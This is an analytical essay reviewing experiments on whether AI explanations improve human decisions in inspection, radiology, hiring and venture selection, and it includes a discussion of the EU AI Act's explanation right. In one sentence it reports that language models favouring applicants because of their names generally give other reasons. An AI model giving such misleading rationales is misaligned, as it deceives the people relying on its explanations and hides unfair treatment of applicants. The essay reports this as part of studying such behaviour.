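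Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words supporting the AI's answer or both possible answers, or an explanation written by an expert. According to Fok and Weld, who co-authored the study, teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, with or without explanations. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, no form of explanation raised average accuracy by more than about one percentage point, and highlighting words for both answers lowered it by about two points on the beer reviews.

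Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. People alone were right 51 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and the AI 87 per cent. Adding a heatmap of influential words to the AI's recommendation raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but a heatmap that highlighted words at random also raised it by 7.

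Random highlighting can't help anyone verify an answer. It probably made the AI seem more authoritative, so people followed it more often, and their accuracy rose because the AI was much better than they were. If the AI had been worse than its users, the same increase in trust would have lowered accuracy. A rise in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether people learned to judge the advice or just accepted more of it.

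Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used tasks with right and wrong answers and compared separate groups of people. People who had both AI advice and an explanation did about half a standard deviation better than people without any help, and 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had only the advice (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

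With an advantage of 0.09 standard deviations, the average person who gets an explanation with the advice would outscore about 54 per cent of people who get the advice alone. If scores on 100 cases have a standard deviation of 10, that advantage is about one extra correct answer.

Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, too little to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

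The near-zero average seems to hide large benefits or harms in only a few settings. After Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average barely changed. Explanations therefore made little difference in most of the tasks researchers chose to study. Verifiable explanations could still do much better, because Fok and Weld's table suggests they are uncommon in this literature.

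### When explanations lead people to reject good advice

The random heatmaps seem to have made people follow the AI more, but other explanations have had the opposite effect. In the bread shop experiment by Altintas and colleagues, participants chose an order for the day, saw the algorithm's suggestion, and then decided whether to switch to it. They did this for 30 rounds. Different groups received different information about the algorithm:

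| Information given | Share of suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| A general description | 45% |
| What the algorithm aims to do | 47% |
| How it calculates each order, step by step | 40% |
| Both the aim and the steps | 36% |
| Its running profit beside the participant's own | 48% |

People who saw both the aim and the steps followed significantly fewer suggestions than those who saw only a general description. Those who saw only the steps also followed fewer, but that difference might have been due to chance. Rejecting the suggestions was usually a mistake, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm. The researchers concluded from participants' comments that being able to reproduce the calculation made people believe they could improve on it.

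Showing the algorithm's running profit raised trust to 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the general description, but people didn't follow the algorithm significantly more often. The researchers recruited the group that saw the profit a few months after the others, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one. The participants were online workers running an imaginary shop for small bonuses, and experienced managers might have behaved differently.

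In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022), DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues found a similar pattern at a large multinational fashion company. Employees decided how many products to send to each store, with recommendations from either an algorithm they could understand or one they could not. According to Altintas and colleagues, the first was a weighted moving average of past sales and the second was a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes sequences. The two performed similarly. When employees perceived high uncertainty, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and made better decisions with it.

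The researchers then interviewed 14 people at the company, including 10 of the decision-makers. Some had rejected the readable model's recommendations because they overestimated how well they understood the causes of sales. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. For example, a planner who sees that the model uses last month's sales might override it after remembering one rainy weekend, even if such corrections usually make the forecast worse.

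Respected colleagues had helped develop and test the algorithm, and the researchers think this may have encouraged employees to accept the opaque model's recommendations. The two models may therefore have differed in more than readability. The study is good evidence that a readable model can lead to worse decisions in a real company, but weaker evidence that readability alone caused them.

People may also judge an explanation by whether it agrees with them. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović's *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) studied counsellors at a European public employment agency who assessed whether newly unemployed people risked staying out of work for at least a year. An algorithm rated the risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellors could keep or change the rating. Counsellors at three of the six job centres in the experiment also saw the six features that contributed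 most to the rating, calculated with SHAP.

The researchers used the counsellors' decisions to estimate which features the counsellors already considered important. When the explanation listed those features, the counsellors became relatively more confident in the final rating. The experiment included only six centres, so differences between them could explain the result, although the researchers argue that this is unlikely. It measured confidence, which can rise without an improvement in accuracy.

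If experts generally react like this, they will most readily accept the reasons they already believed and reject the ones that could teach them something. A grandmaster who doubted one of AlphaZero's moves could test it by playing it out, but a counsellor who doubts that a feature matters would have to wait a year for outcomes and then compare many clients.

### Why heatmaps helped factory workers

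Explanations helped much more in two experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, factory workers at Siemens inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and a quality score from the AI. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the AI located a possible defect.

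The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on defective and faultless products. Workers with the score alone reached 88.6 per cent. Those with heatmaps reached 96.3 per cent, slightly above the AI's own 95.6 per cent, and the heatmaps did not slow them down.

In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, while the AI alone scored 82.2 per cent. The radiologists found 90.4 per cent of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

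Neither experiment included people working without AI, so they can't show whether the teams also outperformed unaided experts. They do show how people responded to correct and wrong predictions:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers followed wrong predictions | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
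| Radiologists followed wrong predictions | 42.3% | 49.2% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones, which is what we would expect if the heatmaps helped them check the AI's work. The radiologists accepted more of both. Their increase for wrong predictions may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the heatmaps helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

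Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It measures how well someone tells correct advice from wrong advice by

$$d'=z(h)-z(f)$$

where $h$ and $f$ are now the shares of all correct and all wrong predictions that people followed, and $z$ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who follows both equally often has a $d'$ of zero, however trusting or sceptical they are. A rough calculation from the average rates gives an increase from 2.6 to 4.1 for the factory workers, but only from 0.8 to 0.9 for the radiologists. Most of the radiologists' gain therefore seems to have come from greater willingness to follow an AI that was usually right.

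A plausible reason for the difference is that the worker can check the heatmap more easily than the radiologist can. If it marks a missing component, the worker can compare that spot with the picture of the faultless product and see whether the component is there. The heatmap also helps a radiologist find a shadow, but it helps much less with deciding whether the shadow is a lesion.

The result also fits Guo and colleagues' theorem. An ideal reasoner could have worked out everything in the heatmaps from the image and the AI's score. But the workers had 35 minutes for 200 images, or about ten seconds each, so showing them where to look could help them catch small defects.

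But the experiments also differ in other ways. The factory AI was more accurate, and the workers may have had an easier task. A better test would give the same experts two kinds of explanation for the same cases, one easy to check and one not.

Visual explanations do not always improve decisions, even for experienced people. In another experiment, dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer from images were no more accurate with the AI's advice and explanations than with its advice alone. An applicant's future performance is even harder to check, because no part of the résumé shows it.

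### Keeping the two judgements independent

If people find it hard to tell good advice from bad, an organisation could use a procedure that doesn't require them to. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, April 2026) proposes having a person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also without AI advice, judges the case and breaks the tie.

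If all three judge independently, and both people are right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_{AI}$, the method is right with probability

$$p_Hp_{AI}+p_H^2(1-p_{AI})+(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is. In the last two, the second person has to choose the right side. With the opening example's figures of 70 per cent for the expert and 75 per cent for the AI, the formula gives about 80 per cent.

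People tend to find the same cases difficult, so their errors are not independent. Berger and colleagues examined ten datasets, including medical diagnoses, fake videos and predictions of re-arrest. When the AI disagreed with the first person, a second person broke the tie. The second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

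People who received the AI's advice directly, by contrast, mostly kept their original answer. They accepted 34 per cent of the AI's correct dissents and rejected 80 per cent of its wrong ones. At these rates, the advised expert would answer about 74 of the 100 cases at the start correctly, and the method with a tie-breaker about 76. The tie-breaker lets through more of the AI's mistakes but still gets more right overall, because correct dissents are more common than wrong ones.

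On all ten datasets, the tie-breaker method was more accurate than ordinary AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In 16 comparisons with people who had received some form of explanation or extra information, the method did better in 11, worse in three and practically the same in two. Explanations had no consistent effect on how well people told correct advice from wrong advice.

Those 11 wins are weaker evidence than they may seem. The 16 comparisons come from only four datasets, and 15 of the comparisons use the book, beer and hotel reviews. In three of the hotel comparisons, people saw highlighted words or similar reviews without the AI's recommendation, and in another they saw the recommendation and the AI's accuracy but no explanation. Berger and colleagues also recombined decisions from earlier experiments, so their results don't show how the method works in a real organisation.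 People might take less care, for example, if they know a colleague will settle any disagreement.

The method also takes more work. The first person and the AI disagreed on 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and each of these needed a second person. Some of the advantage may come from that extra opinion. A fairer test would give the advised experts the same extra labour, perhaps by asking a second advised expert about the hardest cases.

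An organisation that can take on the extra work should choose its tie-breakers carefully. In five datasets where the researchers could compare individuals, the least accurate third of people gained far more from pairing with a top performer than from AI advice. But people whose tie-breaker came from the least accurate third did worse than with AI advice. A company might therefore let junior recruiters make the first judgement and save its best recruiter for disagreements, if it can reliably identify that person.

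All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 per cent of the time, so having a person break a tie was little better than tossing a coin. With the AI at 87 per cent, the formula gives just under 70 per cent, so the company would do much better to follow the AI alone. If Kahneman and Klein are right that experts can barely predict the future value of individual stocks, a second stock picker would also be a poor tie-breaker.

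## Do explanations help people who hire?

A second recruiter is a good tie-breaker only if recruiters can judge applicants reasonably well. An AI must also be able to judge them reasonably well for recruiters to learn from its reasons. Psychologists measure this ability by predictive validity, the correlation between judgements about applicants and later measures of how they did.

### How well anyone can predict job performance

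Employers can combine applicants' test scores, interview ratings and work history with a formula, or ask an experienced person to weigh everything up. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared these approaches in a 2013 meta-analysis, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They looked at how well each approach predicted supervisors' ratings, advancement and training performance for employees, and grades for students. Formulas consistently predicted these outcomes better than experts' overall judgements did, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, using a formula improved prediction by more than 50 per cent, according to the abstract on the blog Decision Science News.

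Suppose the experts' judgements have a validity of 0.2 and the formula's scores have a validity of 0.3. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the people hired will on average outperform the average applicant by

$$r\times\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

standard deviations. Here $r$ is the validity, $p$ is the share of applicants hired, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff score. For an employer who hires 20 of 200 applicants, the fraction is about 1.75. The hires would be 0.35 standard deviations above the average applicant with the experts and 0.53 with the formula. If one standard deviation is worth £10,000 of work a year, the formula adds about £1,750 a year for each person hired.

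*In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (Kuncel, Klieger and Ones, 2014) reports that irrelevant information and applicants' remarks distracted the people making hiring decisions, who also used information inconsistently. It recommends using an algorithm to narrow the field before people make the final choice.

If formulas outperform experts largely because they are consistent, as Kahneman and Klein think, explaining a formula may not help much. An expert could agree with all of its weights and still apply them inconsistently to the next 50 applicants, so she would do better to score the applicants with the formula itself.

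Even good methods predict less than psychologists used to think. Employers see performance only for the people they hire, which shrinks the correlation in their records, so researchers adjust it upwards. A standard correction is

$$r_c=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation among people hired and $u$ shows how many times more widely scores vary among applicants than among people hired. If $r$ is 0.2 and $u$ is 1.5, the corrected value is 0.29. If $u$ is only 1.1, it is 0.22. Researchers often don't know $u$ for a particular study, so they borrow typical values from other studies.

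In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that such corrections were often much too large. Most of the best methods kept their high rank, but their estimated validity fell by 0.10 to 0.20. The researchers still consider these methods useful. Some specialists object that the new estimates depend on too many subjective decisions about when to correct.

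Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, predicted job performance best. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from the professional body for work psychologists in the United States, notes that this challenges 50 years of research favouring tests of cognitive ability. But even a method with a validity of 0.4 would leave 84 per cent of the variation in performance unexplained, so a recruiter could understand it completely and still often be wrong about individual applicants.

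### Better information from AI interviews

If structured interviews work well partly because they are consistent, an AI might be good at conducting them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this in *Voice AI in Firms* with about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The recruiters and the AI followed the same interview guide and could ask their own follow-up questions. In every case, a human recruiter then decided whether to offer the job, based on the interview and a standardised test.

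Applicants interviewed by the AI received a job offer 9.73 per cent of the time, compared with 8.70 per cent for those interviewed by people. Among all applicants, the AI group was 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse on offers and retention.

These three gains overlap, because people can start a job only if they get an offer and can stay only if they start. Offers rose by 12 per cent and starts per offer by about 5 per cent. Among people who started, those interviewed by the AI were about as likely to last a month as the others. AI interviews seem to have helped recruiters find more people who would start, rather than people who would stay longer. This is still a good result, because recruiters who make more offers might accept weaker applicants.

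Staying in a job for a month is a very early measure of success. In the revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended, which could raise concerns about bias, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

Transcripts show that the AI's interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more of the information that recruiters had relied on when they conducted interviews themselves, which may explain why the AI did well. The AI made no recommendations, so recruiters had none explained to them, but they decided differently when it had conducted the interview. They gave less weight to their own score for the interview and more to the language test.

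Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested more directly what recruiters gain from an AI interview. They invited 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. Some recruiters saw only each applicant's résumé and a score for how well it matched the job. Others also saw the AI's report, which rated the applicant on each required skill. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiter had chosen each one.

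The manager passed 46 per cent of the people chosen with the report and 29 per cent of those chosen without it. The estimated difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points. Two of the four authors worked for micro1, which makes the interview software.

Reports like this can help because, unlike the explanations in Guo and colleagues' theorem, they contain new evidence. A résumé can't show whether an applicant knows a programming language. In a second experiment, about 21 per cent of the applicants who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who watched 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96.1 per cent of the AI's judgements about whether the applicant had shown any proficiency. For the military network engineer, an AI interviewer could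 ask what she knows about cloud software instead of lowering her score because her résumé doesn't mention it.

However, Aka and colleagues measured success in another interview and have no data on job performance. People who talk well about their skills may impress both the AI and the hiring manager without doing better work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues that a claim about a later stage of hiring needs new evidence from that stage.

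### When only the recruiter has an important fact

Recruiters may also have information that the AI lacks. For example, the recruiter might phone the engineer's former commander and learn that the engineer moved her unit's network to the cloud. The recruiter should then give less weight to the AI's warning about missing cloud experience, but a well-written rationale might make this harder.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied this situation with 752 people recruited online. Participants played hiring managers and saw ratings from 1 to 5 for each candidate's education and experience. In the second half of the experiment, they also saw a rating for "personality fit", which stood for something they had learned by meeting the candidate. The AI never saw this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

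The correct answer for each candidate came from a formula that the researchers had invented:

$$\Pr(\text{hire})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+1.0\,E+1.2\,X+1.5\,F)}}$$

$E$, $X$ and $F$ are the scores for education, experience and fit, and $c$ is a constant. One point of fit counts as much as 1.25 points of experience. Participants didn't see the formula. Both they and the AI had only ten past decisions from which to work out the pattern. The researchers chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who couldn't see the fit score, but less accurate than people who could.

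This test needs an invented ground truth because, with real applicants, the researchers would not know how the rejected ones would have performed or whether the recruiters' impressions of fit were informative. The formula sets a correct answer for every candidate and makes the private fit score useful by design. Participants who overrule the AI because of a low fit score are therefore, on average, using good information.

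For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and others saw three:

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the fit score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the fit score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
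| Accuracy gained from having the fit score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Everyone relied less on the AI and became more accurate once they had the fit score. But people who saw the AI's reasoning reduced their reliance less and gained less from the score, even if they first made an independent decision. One paragraph of reasoning was about as persuasive as three.

The effects are modest, since an increase of four percentage points in agreement means less than one extra decision in line with the AI over 20 candidates. The accuracy gains compare each group's second half with its own first half. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was sensible. Part of the smaller gain with reasoning may therefore reflect a better start rather than worse decisions later.

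The AI's reasons sounded sensible even though its records left out an important fact, the candidates' fit scores. In one example, it rejected a candidate with an education score of 1 and an experience score of 3 because the employer had previously rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. Yet the ten past cases also included two people with the same education and experience scores, one hired and one rejected. Someone who knew their fit scores might be able to explain the difference.

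Participants did not see the AI's original reasoning either. The researchers had a language model shorten it, and for the longer version they asked for three reasons supporting the decision, written as if the AI were still thinking. The results therefore apply more to polished written rationales than to raw reasoning. This probably makes them more relevant to commercial hiring software, which is likely to present a tidy summary.

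The participants were not a sample of professional recruiters, although 58 to 66 per cent of each group reported some hiring experience. Professionals might trust their own impressions more, but that would help only if those impressions were accurate. Aka and colleagues cite discouraging evidence from a study of real hiring by Hoffman and colleagues, in which managers who overruled the scores from a job test hired people who left sooner than those the test would have selected. If an AI's reasons had persuaded those managers to ignore their impressions, they might have hired better.

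Kuncel's results suggest a way to use private knowledge without deciding whom to trust. The recruiter could rate the applicant's fit from 1 to 5, and the employer could add that rating to the formula, weighted by how well past ratings predicted performance. Useless ratings would then get a weight near zero.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested 410 HR managers in Germany. The managers saw a recreated commercial dashboard that ranked job applicants, then a version with one of three explanations: the important features behind the result, a what-if statement about what would have changed it, or the general criteria the model used for ranking.

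The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each dashboard seemed, and whether they could act on it. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements, for example on whether the person in second place had more suitable skills. The ratings measured how well the managers felt they understood the dashboards, and the number of correct answers measured how well they actually did.

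All three explanations raised the average ratings, from about 2.9 to 3.2 overall. The increase was clear only among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as medium or high. The number of correct answers followed a very different pattern:

| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| What-if statement | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
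| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

Ranking criteria lowered the score in every group, and what-if statements lowered it among managers with little knowledge of AI. The only significant improvement was among managers who rated their own knowledge highly and saw the important features. Choosing at random among three answers would give 1.67 correct out of five on average, so most managers did only slightly better than guessing, with or without an explanation.

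Kalff and Simbeck are suspicious of the one large improvement. The managers in that group scored 1.98 on the plain dashboard, while managers with similar self-rated knowledge in the other groups scored 2.29 and 2.48. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to an unusually low starting score. But the group's 3.35 with the explanation is the highest score in the table, so the explanation may have helped too.

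None of the managers saw the plain dashboard twice, so fatigue or practice could have affected the second set of answers. Neither would easily explain why the three explanations had such different effects, since all the managers completed the same two steps. Scores more likely fell because the extra information made people think they could answer questions when "you can't tell" was correct.

Managers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI understood the plain dashboard worst in all three groups. The most confident member of an HR team may therefore not be the best person to check the software. The study didn't ask managers to choose applicants, so it can't show whether misunderstanding the dashboard would lead them to hire the wrong people.

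### Correcting biased advice

Employers might still hope that explanations will help recruiters notice when an AI treats women or men unfairly. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022; final version at CHI 2024). They asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with an AI recommending an answer each time. The AI was right about eight people, but it labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors, in line with gender stereotypes.

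The researchers trained two models that made the same recommendations about these biographies. One relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words associated with gender, such as "husband", "dance" and "engineering". Some participants saw highlights of the job-related words, some saw highlights of the gendered words, and the rest saw no explanation.

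People who saw the gendered words rated the AI's fairness 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who saw the job-related words. They also overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to overrule. Accuracy was 59 per cent without explanations, 57 per cent with the job-related words and 58 per cent with the gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Always following the AI's recommendations would have given 57 per cent.

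The choice of biographies helps explain this. The AI labelled six women as teachers, but three of them were professors. A participant who decided that the AI was biased against women and overruled one of these labels at random had an even chance of being right. Extra overrides would therefore correct about as many mistakes as they created.

The explanations did change how mistakes were divided between women and men. Without explanations, participants labelled 41 per cent of women professors as teachers, but only 22 per cent of men professors. Highlighting the gendered words shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to 10, while highlighting the job-related words widened it. An employer who wants to spread errors evenly might welcome the smaller gap, but it did not come from better judgements about individuals.

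The job-related highlights accurately explained a model whose mistakes followed gender stereotypes, and they made people more comfortable with its advice. Recruiters may often see similarly reassuring explanations, since language models that favour some applicants because of their names generally give other reasons. The participants were not recruiters, and the researchers left out biographies that the models could classify very easily. People might have caught more of the mistakes in easier cases.

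Warning people about the direction of an AI's errors may help slightly more than listing the words it used. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations designed to draw attention to racial bias in an AI's parole recommendations. The explanations had a slightly positive effect on people's decisions, but the study could not establish that they reduced automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. The evidence so far comes from parole decisions rather than hiring.

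### What a rejected applicant can demand

The engineer may want an explanation so that she can challenge her rejection. The European Union's AI Act generally treats software that filters job applications as high-risk, and it requires developers to design high-risk systems for effective human oversight. It also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation using the system, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* notes. Under Article 86, the employer has to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

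The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products, so the earlier one applies to recruitment software. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so applicants will probably have to wait until December 2027 to rely on it.

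Suppose the employer then writes to tell the engineer that its software scored her application 31 out of 100, that a recruiter used the ranking to choose 20 people to interview, and that the main reasons for her score were her long military career and the lack of cloud software on her résumé. This letter might well satisfy the law, and it could be entirely true even if neither factor is related to job performance. The Act entitles her to learn how the employer reached its decision, but the explanation doesn't have to include evidence that the method picks good employees.

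The letter could still improve some decisions. If the applicant replies that her cloud certificate was on the second page and the software missed it, the employer can correct her score. This helps only if an applicant can recognise the error and she asks. Employers who expect such questions may also stop using systems they can't defend. But they may also prefer criteria that sound respectable in a letter to criteria that predict performance.

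## Do explanations help in strategy and in choosing new ventures?

An employer can compare an applicant with people who have already done the same job. A company that wants to sell something nobody has sold before has no past cases to compare with, so some strategy researchers conclude that an AI trained on past data can't help it much.

### New theories or better predictions

Teppo Felin, Todd Zenger and Matthias Holweg hold this view. Felin and Zenger wrote in 2018 that innovative strategies "depend more on novel, well-reasoned theories than on well-crunched numbers". *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) summarises the argument and then tests language models against people.

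A theory here means an account of what causes what, which a company can use to work out what would happen if it did something new. Hotel records, for example, could not have shown whether travellers would pay to sleep in a stranger's spare room before anyone offered them one. A founder might have had a theory that travellers avoid strangers' homes mainly because they know nothing about them, and that photographs and reviews would therefore solve the problem. The founder could also have used the theory to decide which data to collect. A model trained only on hotel bookings would have had no basis for suggesting any of this.

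Critics of AI in strategy also argue that often nobody can put sensible probabilities on a strategy's outcomes, partly because the company's own actions will change them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The critics add that managers rely on tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and can't fully put into words, so a model trained on text may never acquire it.

Csaszar and many others emphasise the limits of human judgement. People consider only a few factors, remember only a few cases, and answer the same question differently on different days. A language model can combine many weak cues, draw on millions of descriptions of products and markets, and judge the hundredth proposal by the same standard as the first. Experience doesn't always improve people's judgement. Csaszar and colleagues cite a study in which entrepreneurs with experience executing projects were worse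 at predicting how long a product would take to reach the market.

The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Felin and his co-authors are mostly interested in where new strategies come from, and Csaszar and his co-authors in judging options that somebody has already proposed. An AI could be excellent at judging options and still never propose the best one.

They also differ over how valuable a good prediction is. If every competitor can buy the same forecast, it gives none of them an advantage. Csaszar and colleagues accept this, and expect companies to compete through private data, better questions and faster action. Felin's side could reply that a founder gains most from a correct theory that everyone else still thinks is wrong and that the AI's predictions still contradict.

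### A tournament with live ventures

Csaszar and colleagues tested how well AI models judge options on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards products that are often still in development. They chose 30 American technology projects whose campaigns were still running. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and the predictions were posted publicly before the results were known, so no model could have memorised the answers.

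Nineteen language models read summaries of 30 projects, each about 500 words long, that left out the project's name, the name of the website and the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, and predicted which would raise more, for a total of $30\times 29=870$ comparisons per model. The researchers then ranked the projects by how many comparisons each had won.

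They also tested two groups of people with the same summaries. The first was 346 managers recruited online. Each judged three pairs, and the researchers combined their choices into a single ranking. The second was three investors, who were current students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme and had experience in fields such as investment banking and venture capital. They ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any technology.

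The researchers measured the rank correlation between the predicted order and the real one. They also calculated how many pairs each evaluator put in the right order, and how much money the evaluator's top five projects raised, as a share of what the real top five raised:

| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
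| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The introduction and discussion of the article say that the best human ordered about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, but the results section gives 67 per cent. If predictions and outcomes roughly follow a joint bell curve, a rank correlation $\rho$ corresponds to a share of correct pairs of

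$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

For $\rho=0.45$ this gives about 65 per cent, so 67 is much more likely to be right. The best model's lead over the best investor was therefore about 12 percentage points rather than 19.

### How much the models' lead shows

Thirty projects are too few to measure that lead precisely. An approximate 95 per cent interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ projects is

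$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh} r\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

which runs from about 0.52 to 0.87 for the best model and from about 0.11 to 0.70 for the best investor. The researchers compared the two directly by repeatedly resampling the projects, and got a p-value of 0.063. This falls just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold, although they count it as significant at the 10 per cent level. The evidence that the best model outperformed the combined managers is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.001.

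Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best of 19 models, and a company would have had to choose its model before seeing the results. The models' average correlation was 0.51, only slightly above the best investor's. Claude models came near the bottom, despite doing well on common AI tests. In a second sample of 26 projects, with no human evaluators, correlations were slightly lower. The models' ranks in the two samples had a correlation of 0.54, so a model's rank in the first was a useful but unreliable guide to its rank in the second.

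The procedure may have helped the models too. Each model's ranking averaged out the errors in 870 separate judgements, while each investor ranked 30 projects in one attempt. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which might have favoured other versions of GPT-5, although the winner was a Google model. The summaries left out the photographs and videos that Kickstarter's backers saw, and an experienced investor might have learned a lot from them.

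The managers ordered the projects badly overall, but the last column of the table shows that they captured 85 per cent of the top-five money, more than any of the investors. This measure depends mostly on two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised 78 per cent of the top-five money. Anyone who left either of them out of their top five could capture at most 66 per cent. The managers' score shows that they ranked both highly, but two projects are too few to tell whether they are good at picking the most successful projects.

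The published list of projects also allows a simple check on how much foresight the task required. Thirteen projects were physical products, and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The eight that raised the most money were all physical. Ranking every physical product above every digital one, with ties within each group, would have achieved a correlation of about 0.63. With guesses for the tied pairs, this rule would have ordered about 69 per cent of all pairs correctly, slightly more than the best investor did.

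This rule has an unfair advantage because it was derived from the results. But anyone who knows that Kickstarter's backers like gadgets could have thought of it beforehand, even though the summaries did not name the website. Since this single familiar pattern achieves most of the best model's score, the tournament is weak evidence for anything deeper than pattern matching, although Csaszar and colleagues argue that the models' success is hard to explain as surface-level pattern matching.

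Fundraising is also only a proxy for a venture's success, since a campaign can raise half a million dollars and then fail to deliver the product. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the test left out competitors' reactions and how well the evaluator's own company could carry out a plan. They don't claim to have refuted Felin and his co-authors. A fairer test of the theory-based objection would have people rate each project's novelty in advance, then check whether the models' lead shrinks for the most novel ones.

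### Analyses that nobody tested

The prompt asked the models to write an analysis before every choice, using about 300 words to compare the two projects on the problem they solved, their market, competitors, feasibility, appeal to backers and risks. The researchers scored only the choices. They did not test whether the analyses were accurate or whether the choices were based on them, and no human evaluator saw the analyses. Since every model had to write an analysis, the study can't show whether writing one improved the predictions.

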